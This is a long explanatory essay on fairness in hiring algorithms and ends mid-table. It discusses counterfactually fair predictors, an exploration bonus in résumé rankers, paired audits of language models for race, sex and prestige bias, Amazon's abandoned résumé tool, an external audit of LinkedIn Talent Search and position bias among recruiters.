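Deleting race from the data can even create unfairness where there was none. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge these drivers, but it can allow for their preference if it also knows each driver's race, just as the program that knew Ben's group could correct his test score.

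The paper calls a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. This is a stricter test than changing the name on a résumé, because belonging to another group might also have changed the person's schooling and grades. Applying the test requires a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership and other causes produce each grade.

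Kusner and colleagues applied the idea to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year law grades from undergraduate grades and the LSAT, the law-school admission test. They trained four predictors on 80 per cent of the students and measured their errors on the rest. The table shows the root mean square error, which is in the same units as the first-year grade and gives extra weight to large errors.

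| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | The parts of college grades and LSAT that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | An estimate of each student's underlying knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add first predicts each student's college grades and LSAT score from race and sex alone. It then subtracts these predictions from the real results and uses only what is left. On the employer's test, it would subtract Walt's group average of 70 from his score and Ben's group average of 58 from his. Both would be left with zero, so they would tie.

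Fair K assumes that college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades all depend on race, sex and an unobserved quantity, knowledge, which has the same distribution in every group. The program estimates the level of knowledge that best explains each student's results, given their race and sex, and bases its prediction on that estimate alone.

Both methods therefore rely on a version of the "we're all equal" assumption and are designed to remove the whole average gap between groups. For Ben, that gap includes the eight points of skill he lost through his schooling. An employer who needs the work done now would want the ranking to reflect that loss.

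Kusner and colleagues mention versions that remove only some of the ways group membership affects a score. An employer could use one to remove only the test error, but would need evidence beyond the scores to know how large that error is.

To compare the predictors' fairness, the researchers assumed that the model behind Fair K was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. The Full predictor's results changed with race, and the Unaware predictor's changed somewhat less. Neither changed much with sex, because the fitted model gave sex little effect on college grades or LSAT scores. These results depend on the model being true, and the comparison doesn't test that. The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

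The fair predictors' errors were about 5 and 6 per cent larger than the Full predictor's. Some of that loss may not matter. Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades are biased too, and a predictor that leaves out a bias will match biased grades less well. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many popular fairness measures also treat the labels as correct, and that researchers often admit the labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much.

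Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) used the Black and white students from the same survey. Its new method had an error of 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K. An earlier method was about as accurate, with an error of 1.052, but scored 0.088 on the paper's measure of unfairness, compared with 0.009 for the new one. The fairness guarantee still depends on the causal model, and bias can remain if the estimate of a student's ability itself reflects race.

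Better statistics also can't determine which gaps should be removed. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) compared predictors on the law-school data and found that choosing a fair one depends on whether people consider the imbalance in LSAT scores morally permissible.

### Learning about people nobody interviewed

Neither deletion nor a causal correction supplies outcomes for people the employer never tried. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this problem in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 real applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters interviewed about 5 per cent of the applicants, and the company hired about 10 per cent of those interviewed.

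The researchers built one ranker to predict who would be hired if interviewed, training it on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. A second ranker started from the same predictions but added a bonus for unfamiliar applicants:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity measures how far an applicant's record is from the average record, with extra weight on features that rarely vary in the training data. The company interviewed five graduates of Ben's college and hired none, which is compatible with a true hiring rate of up to about 52 per cent, using a standard 95 per cent confidence interval. For a familiar college with 100 hires from 1,000 interviews, the upper limit is about 12 per cent, so a ranker that sorts by the upper limit would put Ben first. If the company interviewed many more graduates of his college and hired few of them, the limit would fall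 and the college would lose its advantage.

The researchers then ran both rankers on 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of these applicants.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Estimated hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
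| Ranker without the bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Ranker with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the rankers are estimates because many of the people they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by treating each interviewed person as representative of similar people who weren't interviewed. Suppose a ranker selects 40 people with one kind of record, and the company interviewed four of them and hired two. The ranker also selects ten people with another kind of record, and the company interviewed five of them and hired one. Each interviewee represents ten people in the first group and two in the second, so the estimate is 22 hires out of 50, or 44 per cent. Counting only the interviewees would give three out of nine, or 33 per cent.

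The method works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. They saw only an online form, but it named each applicant's university, whereas the data recorded only broad university rankings. The method also relies heavily on a few people when interviews are rare, because an interviewed applicant who had a 2 per cent chance of an interview counts as 50 applicants.

The researchers therefore made two other comparisons. The first covered only people who had been interviewed, and added a third model that copied the recruiters' past choices. Each model selected the half of the interviewees it ranked highest. The company had hired 7.5 per cent of those selected only by the copying model and 16.7 per cent of those selected only by the ranker without the bonus. The ranker with the bonus did about as well against the copying model.

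The other comparison was possible because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the people who got past a strict recruiter should have done better at interview, but they didn't. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5 per cent of those to whom the bonus ranker gave high scores and 6.3 per cent of those to whom it gave low scores. That difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the 27 per cent in the table suggests.

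Hiring decisions are also the company's own judgments, so if interviewers were prejudiced, both rankers learned to predict a prejudiced outcome. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 workers. Among them, the people the copying model favoured were less likely to get top ratings, while higher scores from the other two rankers were weakly associated with top ratings.

Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the bonus ranker lowered the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants from 24 to 14 per cent, still above their share of the applicants recruiters selected. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian had earned little bonus in the original ranker. Without that information, the ranker gave Asian applicants larger bonuses for their less common education and work histories. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

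A quota did worse in this setting. When the researchers made the ranker without the bonus select people in proportion to the applicant pool, its estimated hiring rate fell from 32 to about 10 per cent. They think the rate fell because applications arrived continuously and the quota required about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, however strong or weak those applications were.

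These results are reconstructed from old records, so each ranker could learn from an applicant it picked only if recruiters had also interviewed that person. Neither ranker visibly improved over the 16 months. The Black and Hispanic share of the bonus ranker's picks didn't decline in that time, but Li and colleagues note that it would eventually fall if those applicants proved weaker.

### When rankers copy, enlarge, shrink or reverse a bias

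A ranking system reproduces a penalty in its training labels if its input features reveal who received the penalty. When the features reveal this only partly, the bias is smaller. In FairCVtest, the women's share of the top 100 rose from 13 to 23 per cent when the system was given a photograph of each candidate instead of their recorded sex.

A ranker can also copy a penalty exactly and still exclude more of the affected group than the original ratings would have. In the earlier example of a biased test, a penalty of half a standard deviation left group B with 29 per cent of the places when the employer took the top tenth. Suppose supervisors' ratings contain the same penalty, and a ranker predicts them from people's résumés and group membership, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The predictions include the whole penalty but vary only half as much as the ratings within each group,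 because résumés don't capture everything that affects a rating. The penalty therefore equals a full standard deviation of the predictions, and group B gets only 13 per cent of the places.

The company's data didn't show reversal, Rambachan and Roth's finding that prejudice in hiring can make a program favour the group recruiters were prejudiced against. The ranker without the bonus was trained on the outcomes of interviewed people, as reversal requires, but it selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. This is consistent with the theory, because reversal also requires recruiters to have useful information that is missing from the data, and the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters gave no evidence that they had any.

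The labels used to train that ranker may explain its choices better. Black and Hispanic people made up about 9 per cent of those interviewed but less than 5 per cent of those hired. Declined offers can't be the main reason for this drop, because a version of the ranker trained to predict offers selected even fewer of these applicants, under 2 per cent. The interviewers may have been prejudiced, or they may have judged correctly that fewer of these applicants had the skills the company wanted. Interviewing more of them would give a better estimate of how often interviewers approve them, but wouldn't show whether the interviewers are right.

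## Audits of language models that screen résumés

The rankers in the last section learned from an employer's own records. An employer without such records can give a job posting and a résumé to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of general text, and ask how well they match. Nobody can list which parts of that text shaped the answer, so researchers test the model by examining its answers. In a paired audit, they change one item on a résumé and compare the model's decisions on the two versions.

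Researchers audit human employers in a similar way, but they can't send a manager the same résumé a hundred times without revealing the experiment. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can repeat the comparison thousands of times and detect very small effects.

What an audit tests depends on which part of the résumé the auditors change. Changing the name tests for direct discrimination. Changing the university, lowering a grade or adding a career gap tests how the model values qualifications that may reflect earlier disadvantage. A model could give a candidate the same score under any name and still rank him below another because of the university he attended.

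### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested how names affected the decisions of fourteen models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether it would invite the candidate to a phone interview.

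Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from May 2023, accepted only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443:

race gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs. In the table, positive gaps favour white or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

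| Model | Profiles accepted | Race gap | Pairs with different answers (race test) | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03* |
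| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

The oldest model favoured white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. However, the small gaps for Gemini and Grok could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. The sex gaps reversed in the same way.

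Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which adjusts how a model behaves, first overcorrected the bias and then brought models closer to neutral. The results for OpenAI's models fit this account, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But the audit covered only the models' answers, which can't confirm the cause, and the evidence about older models comes from just one model.

The early bias was small in relative terms. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, so the 2.12-point gap meant that white names got only about 2 per cent more callbacks than Black names. In a well-known field experiment from 2004, employers called white names back 50 per cent more often. In percentage points, though, the model's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers.

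A model whose decisions depend on names can still show a gap near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 11.7 per cent of pairs, but it favoured each race almost equally often. It accepted so few profiles that about 45 per cent of its acceptances went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Some of these differences may come from randomness in how the model runs. Others may have nothing to do with race, since two white names might also get different answers. Comparing names within each race would help separate these explanations.

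*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared versions of a résumé that had different names with a copy that had no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. A test that compared only those groups with each other could have missed this effect.

### Why earlier audits found different biases

Two earlier audits found biases against Black men. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a document into a long list of numbers. The closer a résumé's numbers are to those of a job description, the higher it ranks. The researchers added names to 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whose résumés ranked in the top tenth.

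White names did significantly better than Black names in 85 per cent of the tests, and male names did better than female names in 52 per cent. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test that compared them.

These white names appeared about five and a half times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers used white and Black names that were equally common, Black names did better in 52 per cent of tests and white names in 22 per cent. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. The first set of names is more useful to an employer who wants to predict how real applicants will fare, since their names differ in this way, but the second is better for testing whether the models respond to race itself.

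*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An, Huang and colleagues, tested how language models score résumés. According to the researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with experience, education and skills assigned at random. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, which about 35 per cent of applicants did, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7.

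Across both sexes, Black candidates scored an average of only 0.07 points below white candidates, so a test of race alone would have nearly missed the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model, which could hide a similar difference between men and women.

The two audits also got opposite results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The teams used different names, prompts and résumés, and perhaps different versions of the model. A model's generation therefore can't fully explain whether it favours women or men, and an employer who changes the prompt can't assume that an earlier audit still applies.

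Bias may also differ between hiring and other judgments. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models rate people from short, bland introductions that differed only in the name. Hireability was the only quality on which minority names consistently did better, and the effect was clearest for Arab names. A model that favours minority names when asked whom to hire could still describe those people less favourably in a summary for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines such summaries, using résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

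### Universities and prestige

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing both names and universities on résumés. The researchers took 400 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupations, made 80 versions of each, and had twelve models score every version from 1 to 10. The universities were Ivy League schools, historically Black colleges such as Howard and Spelman, women's colleges such as Wellesley, and lesser-known public universities such as Central Arkansas.

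Iso and colleagues found little bias by race or sex in the newer models, but they conclude that bias about education persists in some occupations. Education affected Llama 3.1's scores in 40 per cent of occupations, up from 20 per cent for the previous version.

The reported effects are very small, however. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.1 gave graduates of historically Black colleges at most 0.03 points more than Ivy League graduates, and graduates of women's colleges at most 0.03 points less. GPT-4o treated historically Black colleges and the Ivy League identically. Counting the occupations affected shows how widespread an effect is, but a difference of 0.03 points would rarely change a ranking unless candidates were nearly tied. The detailed results omit the lesser-known universities, which would provide the most direct test of prestige.

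Comparing Howard with Harvard also changes race and prestige together. If a model gives Howard graduates extra credit because it associates the college with Black students, this could hide a penalty for lower prestige. Comparing Howard with a mostly white university of similar standing would isolate the racial association. The name lists also contain errors that would make any sex bias harder to detect. The list of Mexican men includes a Lucía, a Juana and a Blanca, and the list of Ghanaian women includes a Benjamin.

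Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a larger effect of prestige. They asked four models to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, such as hiring a research scientist or awarding a scholarship. Candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored 0.30 points higher than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Changing the name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan made no clear difference.

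MIT is both more prestigious than Guayaquil and in a richer country. A second experiment separated the two factors by adding a prestigious Mexican university, UNAM, and a little-known American one, Framingham State. The average scores were 7.76 for MIT, 7.53 for UNAM, 7.47 for Framingham State and 7.45 for Guayaquil. On average, prestige added about 0.18 points and a US location about 0.13. In the hiring scenarios alone, country had a slightly larger effect than prestige. However, the experiment included only one university of each kind, so the results could reflect something particular to these four.

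Even a premium of 0.30 points could matter in a competitive ranking. If applicants' scores had a standard deviation of one point, the premium would be about the size of the largest grading penalty found in India. In the earlier model, the group given that penalty lost about a quarter of its places in the top tenth. A wider spread of scores would make the effect smaller.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in peer review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten scientific papers under 40 invented author names and four real universities. When the same paper came from a less prestigious university, the model scored its quality 1.0 per cent lower as editor and 0.6 per cent lower as reviewer. It also recommended rejection more often (7.2 per cent, up from 6.7 per cent), though this result is less certain. Averaged over the universities, an author's race or sex changed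 no outcome by more than 0.3 per cent.

These papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Prestige might matter more for weaker papers.

### Signs of social class

Employers who remove names from résumés usually leave in other details that can reveal a candidate's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such details in Singapore. They turned 100 neutral, anonymous résumés into 4,000 versions whose languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. These details could still affect the language model's decision, and asking it to explain that decision may have increased the bias. A language, unlike most hobbies, can be a real qualification for a job with foreign customers.

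*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) uses hobbies to suggest social class in twelve countries. An American candidate might list squash and rowing, hiking and yoga, or television and bingo. The study also varies university tiers and career gaps. Gaps for family care last 14 months and those for layoffs or health recovery last 12, so family care differs from the others in length as well as reason. *SocioEval* (2026) also varies social class while holding other facts fixed, in decisions that include hiring and promotion. An early audit, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models*, covered maternity and pregnancy as well as race and sex.

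A career gap on a résumé is especially hard to interpret. It may mean that someone's skills are out of date, or only that they cared for a sick parent. If a model scores a résumé lower because of a gap, the audit shows the lower score but not whether the gap predicted worse work.

### Equal treatment of names and of people

Suppose a model ignores names but scores graduates of prestigious universities slightly higher. Among equally skilled applicants, 30 per cent of group W and 10 per cent of group B attended one. An employer has one place left and two finalists, one from each group, who are tied on everything except their universities.

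In 27 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.9), only the group W finalist has a prestigious degree, and in 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7), only the group B finalist has one. If a coin toss settles the other 66 per cent, group W gets the place 60 per cent of the time and group B 40 per cent. A name audit would correctly find no direct discrimination. If present skill is the reference qualification, the whole 20-point difference is systemic discrimination.

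A bonus for group B names could close this gap on average, but it would often help the wrong people. A group B graduate of MIT would get it on top of the advantage of a prestigious degree, while a poor member of group W from a little-known university would get no help. A model that favours Black names therefore may not have corrected the disadvantage that comes from other parts of the résumé.

But an employer can't see which applicants are equally skilled, and a university's prestige may be real evidence of skill, because selective universities admit people partly on test scores and may also teach them well. In the earlier models of noisy scores, an employer who knew less about an applicant made better predictions by relying more on averages.

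A third experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache is consistent with this reply. They gave candidates from MIT and Guayaquil a publication either in *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, or in an obscure journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. MIT candidates scored 0.15 points higher than Guayaquil candidates when both had the *Nature* paper, and 0.53 points higher when both had the other paper. The models gave the university less weight when the candidate had a stronger achievement, as a sensible evaluator might. But candidates with *Nature* papers already scored about 8 out of 10, so there may have been less room for the university to raise their scores.

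Howell and colleagues reject the reply for peer review. They say that a university can indicate someone's resources or record, but their model had the paper itself, and the papers were identical. A résumé only summarizes a person's past work, so an employer could still learn something new from the university. Their argument would apply more directly to a hiring system that grades a work sample and also has the candidate's university.

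In another experiment, they had a different OpenAI model invent 8,000 academic CVs, each from only a name, field and university. The model gave permanent posts far more often to people at prestigious universities than to others, although such posts are more common at less research-intensive universities. Prestige may carry some information, but this result gives reason to doubt what the models infer from it.

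An employer could check whether the university premium is accurate by comparing it with employees' later performance, as Cleary's test does for groups. If MIT graduates perform no better than others with otherwise identical résumés, the premium is a mistake. If they perform better by about as much as the premium implies, it is accurate, but Hellman's objection to using the effects of past injustice may still apply. This comparison isn't possible in the audits of prestige described here because their candidates never start work.

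### Whether models find the better candidate

A model could treat every group equally by choosing at random, so *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize the better-qualified candidate. Real hiring records don't reliably show which candidate was better qualified, since the managers may have chosen wrongly. The researchers therefore built pairs of candidates in which one had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more.

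The study began with 186 real job descriptions and listed the qualifications that each one required or preferred. Language models wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then made a stronger version by adding some of the preferred ones and a weaker version by removing some of the required ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose. The table shows results for seven of them. The first three columns are for résumés that Claude wrote, which were slightly harder to judge than Gemini's. The last column shows how often each model correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates for software jobs.

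| Model | Correct, one extra qualification | Two extra | Three extra | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 74% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% | 96% |

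The larger of the two Llama models selected neither candidate in 94 per cent of its errors, even though one was better. The smaller model chose the weaker candidate in 65 per cent of its errors and rarely identified a tie. An employer could send cases with no selection to a human reviewer, but would have no warning when a model chose the weaker candidate.

When equally qualified candidates had awards or memberships that revealed their race and sex, the models wrongly preferred white men 14 per cent of the time and people from the other groups 24 per cent of the time on average. When the models had to choose, white men again did worst overall, but GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model can therefore be good at recognizing qualifications and still favour one group when candidates are equally qualified.

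This test takes the employer's list of qualifications as given. Suppose a posting lists advanced maths as a preferred qualification, and Walt's school taught it but Ben's didn't. If their records are otherwise the same, the model is correct only if it chooses Walt. The test shows whether the model can apply the posting's criteria, but not whether advanced maths improves job performance or whether access to it was fair. It also leaves out the common case in which each candidate has a qualification the other lacks.

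### What synthetic résumés leave out

Castleman and colleagues also tested the models on anonymized résumés that people posted online. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average, so results from tidy, artificial résumés probably overstate how accurate the models are.

Changing one item at a time shows what causes a difference in results, but real résumés differ in many ways at once. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used words like "repaired" and "competed". An audit that gives both sexes the same text cannot measure any effect of these word choices, just as identical letters would have hidden the disadvantage in the recommendation-letter experiment.

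Paired audits that use invented résumés also can't count anyone who doesn't apply because they expect rejection. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used real applications, but notes that these too include only people who chose to apply for a particular job. Its records also lack applicants' age and disability status, so it couldn't test for bias on those grounds.

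A language model used to write the test résumés may also make one version sound more capable when it changes the candidate's group. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, reduce this risk by writing a neutral résumé first and adding the personal detail separately. They also recommend using one family of models to write résumés and another to score them, because a model may give higher scores to résumés written in its own style.

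Their audit measures changes in rank as well as in score, which most of the others don't. In Gao and colleagues' test, a model could accept both people in a pair, so accepting one never excluded the other. In a real ranking with ten interviews, a change of a few hundredths of a point can move someone from tenth to eleventh and out of the interviews. Rankings can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to group membership. In Yashwant and colleagues' example, even the neutral version of the résumés triggered a borderline warning on one measure.

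*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applicants' résumés with people's ratings of the same résumés. The two correlated only weakly, and GPT-4's ratings differed no more between racial and sex groups than the human ratings did. This is some evidence that the model didn't add much bias to that of the human raters. But if unequal schooling or earlier rejections had weakened some applicants' résumés, both sets of ratings could reflect that.

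## Hiring systems in use, recruiters and the courts

Audits with invented résumés can't show how a system treats real applicants, and employers seldom release the records that would. Most public information about the best-known case, Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, comes from five people who spoke to Reuters for a 2018 report.

In 2014, Amazon's engineers started building a tool that rated job candidates from one to five stars. It learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the engineers had noticed that it favoured men for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the tool treat those terms neutrally but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't penalize others. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

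Reuters didn't report what label Amazon's résumé-ranking tool learned from, how large the penalties were, or how women compared with men who had similar records, so its account doesn't establish that the tool copied past prejudice, as people often say. If the program simply rewarded résumés that resembled the ones Amazon usually received, it could have penalized women even if managers had judged every applicant fairly. Reuters's sources said it often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, so bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't deny that they had looked at its recommendations.

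### An outside audit of LinkedIn

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to find people by job title, skills and experience. LinkedIn retrieves the members who match and scores them on how qualified they seem and how likely they are to reply. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that LinkedIn added to balance the sexes. LinkedIn fills each place in the list with the best-scoring person from whichever sex is furthest below its share of the people retrieved. If 30 per cent of those people are women, the first ten places include three women and the first 25 include seven or eight. The scores then affect only how people rank against others of the same sex.

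LinkedIn measured the result with a quantity called skew:

skew = log(group's share of the top *k* places / group's share of everyone retrieved)

LinkedIn reported that the new step raised average MinSkew, the lower of the two sexes' skews, from −0.259 to −0.011 for the first 100 places. The more underrepresented sex went from about 77 per cent of its proportional share to about 99 per cent.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues checked this without LinkedIn's permission, using a cheap recruiter account. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York, repeated many of them on five consecutive days, and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred each candidate's sex from the first name, and this matched their own reading of the profile in 95 per cent of the 5,700 cases they checked. The table shows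 the average MinSkew they found, and its last column converts this into a share.

| Places | Average MinSkew | Share received by the sex that did worse, relative to a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

These figures are far from LinkedIn's −0.011, but some of the difference is due to chance. MinSkew is negative whenever either sex falls short of its share of the pool, so even a shuffled list scores below zero. If women were 30 per cent of a large pool, a random order would average about −0.22 for the first 25 places and −0.09 for the first 100. The lists were less balanced than a random order would be, and the imbalance near the top mostly favoured men.

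In searches for specific positions, women's share of the first 25 places was on average a modest 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, or about one fewer woman among the 25. When the researchers shuffled their lists, the shortfall was still 2.7 points, so LinkedIn's ranking accounts for only part of it. By the third or fourth page, men and women were nearly in proportion to the pool, but many recruiters never get that far.

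The audit can't establish why its results differ from LinkedIn's. The account didn't show people more than three connections away, so a list that was balanced across all members could look unbalanced to the account's user. Wrong guesses about sex would also add some imbalance, though they wouldn't explain why women did worse mainly at the top. LinkedIn may also have changed its method since 2019.

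Neither audit tests whether the candidate pool is fair. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) discusses whether a list of 80 per cent men is unfair if women make up only 20 per cent of the qualified people. Such a list has a skew of zero because its proportions match the pool's. If earlier employers had kept women out of the job titles a recruiter searches for, those women would be missing from the pool, and matching its proportions would not correct for their absence.

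Behzad and colleagues also measured how long people kept their places. In general searches by job title, 81 per cent of the women in the first 25 places had left them four days later, compared with 73 per cent of the men. Across the searches, the difference was about 7 percentage points for the first 25 places, but there was no difference for the first 75. A recruiter who came back during the week would therefore be less likely to see the same women again than the same men. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had dropped down the list or found jobs.

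They found no consistent pattern by race. Their method for inferring race from names was much less accurate, agreeing with human readers only 72 per cent of the time even when it only separated white people from everyone else. LinkedIn also has little data on race, since only about 6 per cent of its American members have stated theirs. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) lists race and ethnicity among the hardest facts to obtain for fairness checks, because of legal limits and cultural sensitivity.

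### A system that used games instead of résumés

An employer worried about unequal schooling might prefer a measure that doesn't depend on school records. The software company pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. It also tried to remove group differences before using a model.

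In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined the results of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6 per cent of individual positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, after a correction for the number of positions tested. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

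Removing grades and degrees therefore didn't remove the disparities. The data can't show where they came from. The games may have measured skills that schooling affects, the employees used as examples may have come mostly from one group, or the groups may have differed in how well they suited particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predicted performance.

Pymetrics also reused people's game results for 330 days, so the same result could affect their applications to different employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, the share rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Applicants whose game results were wrong had less of a second chance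 elsewhere than they might have expected.

### What people do with the order of a list

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) tested how the order of a list affects who makes a shortlist. They asked 142 online workers in Europe to choose one or three people from lists of 10 or 20 invented candidates, for ten jobs each. Half the candidates had European names and half had non-European names. Some of the non-European candidates had studied and worked in Europe, while others had foreign schools and employers and described their experience in less common terms. The researchers designed the two groups to be equally suitable.

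People chose from the bottom half of the list only about a quarter of the time. This was partly reasonable, because the lists put better-rated candidates higher within each group. The clearest evidence of position bias is that only 31 per cent of choices came from the bottom half even for jobs such as warehouse work, where the researchers had made all the candidates about equally suitable. Showing full profiles, rather than making people click for details, raised the overall share of choices from the bottom half from 22 to 27 per cent. Telling people that an AI had selected the candidates made no clear difference.

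The researchers ordered the candidates in three ways. One order followed other workers' ratings of suitability, one mostly put Europeans first, and one mostly put non-Europeans first. The table shows how much lower a non-European candidate's chance of selection was than a European's. The last column covers the half of the conditions in which people chose most often from the top of the list.

| Order of the list | All conditions | Strongest position bias |
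|---|---|---|
| Mostly Europeans first | 22% lower | 41% lower |
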